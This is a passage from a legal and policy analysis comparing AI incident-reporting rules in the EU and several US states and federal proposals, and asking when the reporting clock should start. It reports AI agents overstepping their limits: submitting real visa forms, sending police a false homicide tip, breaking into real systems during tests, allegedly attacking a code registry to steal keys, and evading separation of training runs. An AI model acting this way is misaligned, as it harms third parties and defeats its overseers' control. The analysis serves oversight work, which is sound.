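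The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The duty also applies if the signatory suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", so it does not have to prove that the model caused the harm. In the warehouse case the developer knew of its model's involvement on 1 March, so the first report is due on 11 March even if the engineers have not found the log by then. The Code allows a later report only in exceptional circumstances.

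The first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response, and anything the provider recommends the authorities do. A root cause analysis can wait, as can any related patterns from the provider's monitoring of the model, such as data on near misses. The Code also requires signatories to record in the report which information they do not yet have. The warehouse developer could therefore describe the accident, list both explanations for the failed stop order, and state that it does not yet know which is right.

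The signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. If the warehouse developer files on 11 March, its intermediate reports are due by 8 April and 6 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, its final report is due by 19 July.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer can do this without having found the cause, for example by putting a separate off switch on the machinery. The final report must still include the root cause analysis. Signatories must note any missing information in every serious incident report, so a developer that has searched for the cause without success can presumably say so and close the case. A developer that is slow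 to take corrective measures also delays its final report, but it must keep filing reports every four weeks until then.

Some rules resemble the EDPB's practice under the GDPR. A signatory may report several similar incidents together, as long as it meets the deadline for the first. It must keep its documentation for at least five years. It does not have to report near misses separately.

The Code is less clear about stolen weights. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it also adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention such breaches. If a thief has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, a signatory could argue that none of the harms listed in the definition has occurred and that it owes no report. The five-day category would then apply only to thefts that had already led to one of those harms. The drafters can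 hardly have intended that, so a cautious signatory would report the theft.

The Commission has published a reporting template for these models and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, and points out that the template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The EDPB's draft form has boxes for this, which the AI Office could easily copy.

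#### What happens if a developer misses a deadline

The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that files on day 14 instead of day 10 has broken a commitment but not necessarily the law, which is set out in Article 55. According to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The Code states, however, that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

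A developer that has not signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but no text specifies a deadline in days or how often to send updates. The AI Office would probably judge the developer's reporting by the Code's deadlines, though Article 55 does not require it to.

Since 2 August 2026, providers of general-purpose models have faced fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million.

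### Article 73, for high-risk systems

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents. The Act regulates these systems strictly because of how people use them, for example to screen job applicants. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on a frontier developer's model, the firm reports under Article 73 and the developer reports under Article 55. The developer has to report under Article 73 only if it markets a high-risk system itself.

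The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general deadline of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning unlawful conduct that affects people in several member states. Within these limits, the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

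Paragraph 5 allows the provider to submit "an initial report that is incomplete, followed by a complete report" where this is necessary to report on time. If the warehouse agent were a high-risk system and its provider had heard of the death on 1 March, it would have to file a report by 11 March, even if it did not know the cause, and complete it later. The Act sets no deadline for the complete report.

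The deadlines start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", the organisation that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident. Read literally, this could mean that the provider's deadline starts when the warehouse learns of the incident. In the Twitter case, the Irish regulator had to argue at length for a similar result under the GDPR, because Article 33 refers only to the controller's awareness. But the deadline provision does not specify when the deployer's awareness is "applicable". It may matter only where the deployer files the report itself.

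After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters when nobody knows the cause, because engineers may first want to retrain or patch the model, which could destroy the best evidence of why it failed.

Providers report to the market surveillance authority (the national product safety regulator) in the country where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office where it is responsible for enforcement. Member states set the penalties. Under Article 73, providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Latham & Watkins cite critical infrastructure under NIS2 as an example from the Commission's draft guidance. A critical infrastructure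 operator would report other incidents in the 24-hour and 72-hour stages set by NIS2.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) published a draft for consultation in late September of that year and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. A final version may still be of little use to most frontier developers because the draft expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. When Article 73 takes practical effect also depends on the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed to postpone in its Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers therefore need to check the current date for their type of system.

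### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws have much in common. They cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they combine incident reporting with transparency duties and published safety frameworks, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. They also define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four events:

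- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a manner that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

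A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident by doing one of several things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to any of the three states. Only deception can be reportable without injury or damage, and the developer must judge how far it raises the risk of a catastrophe.

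Under these definitions, whether an event counts as an incident depends partly on its cause. In the warehouse case, the death is certain, but it is a critical safety incident only if it resulted from a loss of control. The laws of New York and Illinois do not define "loss of control". If the stop order never reached the model, the developer could argue that a cable failed and nobody lost control of the model. Under the EU's Code, this argument would not affect the deadline, because a suspected link between the model and the death is enough.

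#### When each state's clock starts

In California a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the deadline at 72 hours after the developer learns facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the State Senate's version, also allows 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" when it has a reasonable belief that one has, which is the test Illinois uses. The belief usually comes first. A developer that has the facts on Monday and makes its formal determination on Friday could try to count from Friday, but it should not rely on that reading, because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless.

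If the warehouse developer formed a reasonable belief only when it found the log on 9 March, its reports to New York and Illinois are due on 12 March, and its report to California would be due by 24 March. The EU's Code requires a report by 11 March, so its 10-day period ends before New York's 72 hours do. A state regulator could argue that the staff's account of the accident already supported a reasonable belief on 1 March, which would make New York's deadline 4 March. The Dutch authority made a similar argument when Booking.com wanted to check its own logs first.

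All three laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, once it finds that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured. This rule could apply on 10 March if the same agent were running in other warehouses. California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" this rule. It is somewhat unclear whether the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so the safe course is to make both.

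#### What a state report contains, and whether anyone must update it

The reports are very short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The reporting systems in California and New York must collect the same items, plus whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of the laws requires the developer to explain the cause, list victims or describe remedies. They do not expressly allow incomplete reports, but they require so few items that a developer has little to leave out. The reasons will often be the hardest item to provide, since the developer may have to claim a loss of control before it is sure one occurred.

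Under all three laws, a developer that learns more after the first report "may file an amended report". This is the main difference from the GDPR, which makes the follow-up compulsory. Suppose that in June the warehouse developer traces the failure to a training method it has used in several other models. The Code would require it to include this in its next report to the AI Office. The state laws would not require it to report the discovery unless it revealed a new incident or an imminent danger.

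New York could close this gap without a new law. The act allows the responsible office to consider further reporting requirements, including for information that follows a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That should protect a developer whose careful first account turns out to be wrong, at least where the account concerns catastrophic risk.

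LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. A developer could file a truthful three-sentence report in Illinois and retrain the model the next day, leaving nothing for the agency to examine if it asks questions later. Article 73, by contrast, requires an investigation and restricts changes to the system.

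#### Recipients, penalties and start dates

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and Illinois's go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. New York's go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The office opened a portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

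The penalties are small compared with the EU's. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original act set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, but amendments signed on 27 March 2026 reduced them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's law. The amendments kept New York's shorter deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White call part of a marked departure from the California model.

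In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, can be penalized for failing to do so. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model but few customers would therefore face no fine under these provisions if it didn't report.

The Governor of Illinois signed the state's act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The act requires safety frameworks and independent audits from 2028, but its reporting section has no start date of its own. Illinois laws passed before June normally take effect on the following 1 January, and the legislature passed this one on 29 May. The reporting duty therefore probably begins on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the two states' 72-hour windows match.

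California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and gain the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to his announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Few of these would be reportable under SB 53 unless someone was injured. The recommendations are not law, so SB 53's 15-day deadline and optional amendments still apply.

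### The White House demand and the federal guidance

The federal government became more active after Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its models in October 2026. In one case, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

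The visa applications were probably neither a serious incident under the AI Act nor a critical safety incident under the state laws, because no one died, no infrastructure failed, and the model apparently did not deceive Anthropic to get around its controls. Anthropic could therefore have kept quiet about them without breaching any of these reporting duties.

The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to report incidents with their models immediately and repair any damage quickly. This demand is broader than any of the statutes and, as worded, covers the visa applications. But it comes from the executive, and Hoefer describes no definition of an incident, deadline in hours or penalty. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks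 and other incidents to federal officials.

"Immediately" also leaves open when the reporting period starts. In July, another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard of it in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the incident.

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that will also receive the CIRCIA reports. The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that undermines the limits its operator set or the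 operator's ability to oversee it. The action doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. By this definition, the visa applications look like a control incident.

The definition excludes actions directed mainly by an outsider, for example through a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the agent reads). A developer may need weeks to rule out such outside direction, so at first it may not know whether it has had a control incident or a cyberattack. This matters little in a voluntary scheme, because the developer can report the event and classify it later. If Congress based a legal duty on the definition, it would have to decide what a developer should do before it can classify the event.

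The agencies also define a control near miss, an event that did not become an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Developers can share information on both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the practices, developers should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report, and should strengthen their controls before the system resumes operation. The practices cover much of what LaRoche finds missing from the state laws, but they are voluntary.

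### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty with a 72-hour deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would apply to any developer, regardless of revenue, that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The July version has much wider triggers than the state laws. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and deception against them even without proof that it raised catastrophic risk. The developer of the warehouse model, for example, would have to report a loss of control even if the machinery had stopped before it reached the worker. But the report would need to include little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The bill would leave the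 rest to later regulations, which may or may not require updates and a final report.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress has two other major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under both, the government would learn about dangerous models partly by examining them itself, so it would depend less on the companies' reports. An evaluator inside a company could also hear of an incident before anyone has decided whether it meets a legal definition.

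None of the three is law as of early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, though the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced the states' rules on incident reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states let developers meet certain state obligations by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. A developer could then send one federal report, with a copy to New York, instead of a separate one to each state.

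### Which of these duties are staged

| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | First report due | Incomplete report allowed? | Updates | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident; models with systemic risk | Not specified | Without undue delay | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
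| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident; also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes, with gaps recorded | Compulsory for signatories: every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | As for Article 55 | None of its own |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident; high-risk systems | Awareness of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days at the latest | Yes, expressly | A complete report must follow; no deadline | National market surveillance authority or AI Office | Set by member states |
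| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Not mentioned, but little content required | Optional | Cal OES; police or a safety agency in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Not mentioned, but little content required | Optional | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a safety agency in an emergency | $1 million, then $3 million |
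| Illinois (probably from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Not mentioned, but little content required | Optional | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or a safety agency in an emergency | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Not specified | Immediately | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Federal officials, through a process still to come | None announced |
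| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | After-action report recommended | NIST, NSA and CISA | None |

Only two of these regimes, the Code of Practice and Article 73, follow the GDPR in both allowing gaps in the first report and requiring the company to fill them later. The Code is more detailed, and it improves on the GDPR by fixing the interval between updates and requiring a final report. Article 73 has two steps, although a provider could take a long time over the second. However, the Code is voluntary, and Article 73 applies to a frontier developer only if it sells a high-risk system. A developer that has not signed the Code and sells only access to its model has a binding duty to report under Article 55, but that article does not prescribe stages.

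The three state laws permit updates but do not require them. They come closest to expecting one complete report, but that report needs only a date, a few reasons and a short description. New York's law has a 72-hour deadline like the GDPR's, but a developer can satisfy the law with a single early report and never explain what happened. California's 15-day deadline leaves more time to investigate, but the developer does not have to report what it finds.

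The White House demand has no stages so far. The agencies' practices lead from preserved evidence to a root cause analysis and an after-action report, and they cover incidents the statutes miss, such as the visa applications. If Michael's process covered the same incidents and required updates, the United States would have a reporting system for AI close to the GDPR's design, though it would still need a law to make developers use it.

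## Deciding what must be reported and when the clock starts

A data breach usually shows up in the logs, as it did for the optician. But many AI rules require a report only if a model caused harm, and whether it did is often unknown when the incident is discovered, as it was in the warehouse.

These uncertain rules leave the decision to the developer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. To change that, a law must name an event that a developer can recognise before being able to explain it, and specify how much the developer must know before the clock starts.

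### Four possible triggers

The narrowest trigger, used by the AI Act and most of the state definitions, is harm that has already occurred. It works well for visible accidents such as deaths, which have a clear date and which outsiders will hear about anyway. The authority also receives few reports, nearly all of them about something important. But harm comes at the end of an incident, so an agent could break into forty companies' servers without the developer having to report it. A developer that has not found the cause of a harm can also argue that it does not owe a report yet.

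Requiring a report when the developer suspects a causal link, as the EU's Code of Practice does, solves the second problem. It is a large improvement for accidents with unknown causes, like the one in the warehouse. But it still requires a harm, and somebody at the developer has to connect that harm with the company's own model. If a hospital's records system fails after an intrusion and nobody realises that the intruder was an AI agent, no developer will suspect that its model was involved.

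A third option is to require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary, whether or not anyone was hurt. The federal definition of a control incident works this way, and in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) the boundaries include the operator's "explicit or implicit policies". This trigger is the closest to a breach under the GDPR, because the developer can often establish from its logs that a boundary was crossed, such as when an agent sent a form to a real website, even if nobody knows why it happened.

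The difficulty with a boundary trigger is that somebody must already have set the boundary. In September 2026 Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. The operator wanted them to hack, but not those targets, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Whether the intrusions were "uninstructed" is therefore debatable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company has since asked outside testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", which is an instruction an agent can disobey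 rather than a statement that may be wrong. A boundary trigger works much better when developers write limits as instructions, but it also gives them a reason to write fewer limits. The words "implicit policies" are meant to counter that, though they also lead to more disputes.

The fourth trigger depends on a safety case, a document in which a developer sets out claims and evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a safety case for national security risks before releasing a frontier system, and report any event that weakens one of its claims. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If a hobbyist then did this with the model's help, the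 developer would have to report it, even if the hobbyist caused no damage.

This trigger selects events by what they reveal about a system's danger, and the developer knows in advance which claims to watch. Ortega defends it by comparison with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, whose incident rules have clear criteria and include near misses. However, the developer writes the case, so a company that claims little will have little to report, and a law would need an authority willing to reject vague cases. "Weakens" also has no lower limit. A new academic paper or a slightly worse test result could weaken a claim a little, so the law would also need a word such as "materially". Ortega's proposal covers only extreme threats from publicly released systems, though he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

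### RubyGems: a report that may or may not have been due

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download packages of Ruby code. On 12 May 2026, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced a major attack involving hundreds of packages, some carrying exploits. The registry stopped accepting new accounts while the team dealt with the attack. Four months later, on 11 September, the independent researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

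Willison (2026) reviews that evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the code looked machine-written. The packages also used similar tricks to fetch the same sort of files as agents that had earlier taken over some disused wikis. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own, and Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence. Many of the packages misused a documentation website to copy public data from UK government sites, probably for some research task. Others tried to steal API keys, which work like passwords for software, through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. Nobody has established whether they got any.

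A European Commission spokesperson confirmed a week later that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had by then said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

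If OpenAI is right, it has a good argument that it did not have to report the incident under the AI Act, because nobody died and a temporary stop to new accounts is not an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The researchers' version may lead to the same result, since an attempted theft of keys is not on the Act's list of harms either. The dispute over whether the agents attacked anyone might therefore make no difference to whether the Act required a report.

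OpenAI had reported one earlier incident to the AI Office: the July intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had not reported the takeover of a German-language wiki. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. Specialists disagree about whether the EU AI Act required even the Hugging Face report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that the Act may not require reports on future incidents of this kind. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to file the report.

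A threshold this unclear is hardest on cautious companies, which file reports they may not owe and get bad publicity for it. It also makes a company that stays silent difficult to fault. The AI Office had to learn of the RubyGems attack from outside researchers, and the registry's maintainers fought the attack in May without knowing whom to call.

### Near misses and events during testing

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish four stages. A hazard is a flaw in a system, and it becomes a situation when the system meets an outside environment in which the flaw matters. The situation then leads to either a near miss or a harm event. Anthropic's findings from 2026 show how much the numbers differ between stages. During a month-long freeze in the spring, it flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults that count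 as hazards, ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating. A later check of internal tests found several misconfigured sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that models had made use of without compromising any outside system, which is roughly a near miss. Only four cases were intrusions into real systems.

A legal duty to report every hazard would be unworkable, since developers find and fix hazards all the time. Near misses are more useful to an authority than hazards, because they often have the same causes as accidents and there are more of them to learn from than there are accidents. But Wei and Heim, who studied nine industries from aviation to pesticides, found that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. People who expect a fine for what they disclose will disclose less. This favours a periodic, penalty-free summary of near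 misses alongside compulsory incident reports.

A near miss deserves its own report if it got past all the developer's controls and did no harm only by luck. For example, one of Anthropic's models sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, who never followed it up because their system had treated it as spam. Nothing Anthropic had done would have stopped the police from wasting time investigating it.

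Some test results should be exempt from reporting, but a blanket exemption for tests would be a mistake. Developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose in order to study it, and a duty to report it every time they succeed would fall most heavily on those who test most. The state laws therefore exclude deception that a test was designed to elicit. But many of the gravest known events of 2026 happened in tests. Models in cybersecurity tests often run without their usual safeguards and are told to be persistent, and NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for training and evaluation for reasons like this. If an agent breaks into a company's server during a test, the company suffers the same harm as it would outside one.

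The exemption should therefore cover only what happens inside the test environment. A model's attempt to escape from a sandbox, in a test of whether it will try, is a research result, but it becomes an incident if the model gets out and reaches someone else's computer. Some events fall between the two because they stay inside the company but defeat a control. OpenAI disclosed one on 16 September, in which models used an internal software store to swap answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

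Applied to the cases so far, the four triggers give quite different results:

| Event | Harm has occurred | Suspected link to harm | Crossed boundary | Weakened safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse death | Only if the model contributed | Yes | Only if the model ignored the order | Yes, if the case relies on stop orders |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if agents tried to steal keys; otherwise arguable | Yes, if the case relies on monitoring to notice such activity |
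| Visa applications | No | No | Yes | Depends on the claims |
| False police tip | No | No | Probably, through an implicit limit | Depends on the claims |
| Message board between training runs | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the case relies on keeping runs apart |

No single trigger covers every incident. The best combination is probably to use a crossed boundary as the main trigger and a suspected link to serious harm as a second. The second would cover accidents like the one in the warehouse, where nobody can say at first whether the agent crossed a boundary. A law could add the safety-case trigger once developers write safety cases precise enough for an incident to show that they are wrong.

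### Four dates for every incident

An incident happens, and then the company detects it, understands it and reports it. A company may detect the theft of a laptop an hour after it happens, but detecting an incident involving AI agents can take months, because a developer records far more activity than anyone reads.

The police tip is the best-documented example. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) puts the submission at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a police page about an unsolved homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False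 Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, told the police in early October and published the case on 9 October. Publication came 83 days after the tip, and for the first 72 of those days no one at the company knew about it. A deadline that starts at awareness could have shortened only the remaining 11 days. Counting from 28 September, a 72-hour limit would have ended on 1 October and a 15-day limit on 13 October, so even the 72-hour limit would have removed little of the delay that the police criticised.

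The visa forms show how slow detection can let a problem recur. Anthropic's model submitted one application in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If the company had caught the May form within a few weeks, it could have repaired the test before the model submitted the other nineteen. Anthropic rates the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and says it has notified each government agency involved, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The rating seems fair for twenty incomplete forms that nobody processed, but a model that could submit forms unnoticed for months might have submitted worse ones.

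The date when a developer understands why an incident happened is the least useful starting point for a deadline. On 28 September a reader of the log could see what the model had done, but it is harder to tell why it posed as a witness. At the end of August, Anthropic offered a preliminary explanation for the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. The models seemed to have kept believing they were in a simulation and to have pursued their task recklessly. The company had still not determined how far they had realised that the internet was real.

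### Actual knowledge, reasonable certainty, and what the company should have known

Under an actual-knowledge rule, the clock starts when someone at the company knows that an incident has occurred. An authority can usually prove this from a message or a ticket, but the rule rewards companies for not looking. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did. A company that reviews one transcript in a hundred will on average discover one isolated incident in a hundred, and the clock never starts for the rest.

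The EDPB's test of reasonable certainty works for AI if the law specifies what the developer must be certain about. A developer may never be certain of the cause, but it can become certain within an afternoon that an agent crossed a boundary, as happened with the police tip. RubyGems is a harder case because the evidence came from outside. On 11 September OpenAI faced a detailed public accusation that it could compare with its own logs, much as Booking.com could after the second hotel email. OpenAI was investigating on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Once the company stated that its agents had used the registry, it was certain of that and uncertain only about the exploits. If that use itself broke a limit, a boundary trigger would have started the clock by then, and the first report would have listed the exploits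 as an open question.

The strictest option is to start the clock on the day the company should have known about the incident. Willison sees two explanations for OpenAI's silence before September and considers both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. If the clock started only when the company actually knew, only the second would be a violation, which is a strong argument for the stricter rule.

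Taken literally, however, "should have known" would make almost every report late, because a developer holds the log from the second the agent acts and in theory could have known at once. Anthropic's fourth break-in took place in January 2026. The company's July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and the company found it in August while assembling material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. If the clock had started in January, the extra search would only have shown that Anthropic was seven months late. Such a rule would discourage companies from searching old logs.

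A workable law would separate the duty to report from the duty to detect. The reporting clock would start once a developer was reasonably certain that an agent had crossed a boundary, or that a model may have contributed to a serious harm. The detection duty could, for instance, require developers to monitor runs with live internet access as they happen and review the rest within a fixed time. Such monitoring is feasible, at least for the riskiest runs. In August Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. With detection covered separately, "should have known" would apply only if the company received a specific alert or outside complaint and failed to follow it up, which is close to how the Irish authority used the standard against Twitter.

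### Whose knowledge counts

In a company of thousands, an engineer may learn of an incident on Monday, the security team on Wednesday and the lawyers the week after. If only the lawyers' knowledge counts, the company can delay its deadline by not telling them. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme published on 16 September 2026, any employee may flag a suspected case. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the safety and alignment teams then put the case on one of three tracks ("ready for disclosure", "minor investigation" or "larger investigation"), and employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

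This is a good way to collect suspicions, but if the legal clock started at classification, a company could set its own deadline by choosing when to classify a case. DORA limits financial firms' ability to do this by capping the time between becoming aware of an incident and reporting it. For AI, the clock could start when anyone whose job includes examining such cases has the decisive facts. It would start no later than two days after any employee raised the matter, unless a reviewer had cleared it in writing by then.

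OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that an automated flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The monitor can also miss problems. An automated flag should therefore count as an alert, which starts the short investigation, but the reporting clock should not start before a person has reviewed the flag.

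Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. If a reviewer dismissed a real incident in the same way, treating the company as aware from that moment would be harsh, but ignoring that someone had seen the evidence would be too lenient. The rule could depend on whether the reviewer recorded a reason. If the reviewer made an honest mistake and recorded the reason, the clock would start only when someone reopened the case. A dismissal without a recorded reason would count as awareness.

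Outside testers complicate this further. One evaluation partner had built the tests in which all four Claude break-ins occurred. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its own testing. These testers are in much the same position as processors under the GDPR, and they should likewise tell the developer without delay. The contract should name a person to receive these messages at weekends.

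### How many false alarms are too many

The less certainty a law requires before a developer must report, the more false alarms will be reported. To illustrate how quickly they grow, suppose, using invented numbers, that human reviewers at a large developer receive 1,000 alerts a month, of which 20 are real incidents. Under a low threshold, the developer reports everything it cannot rule out at first look, say 95% of the real incidents and 10% of the false alarms. Under a high threshold, it reports only what it can confirm with reasonable certainty within the first few days, say 70% of the real incidents and 1% of the false alarms.

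| Per month | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents reported | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| False alarms reported | 98 of 980 | About 10 of 980 |
| All reports | 117 | 24 |
| Share that are real | 16% | 58% |

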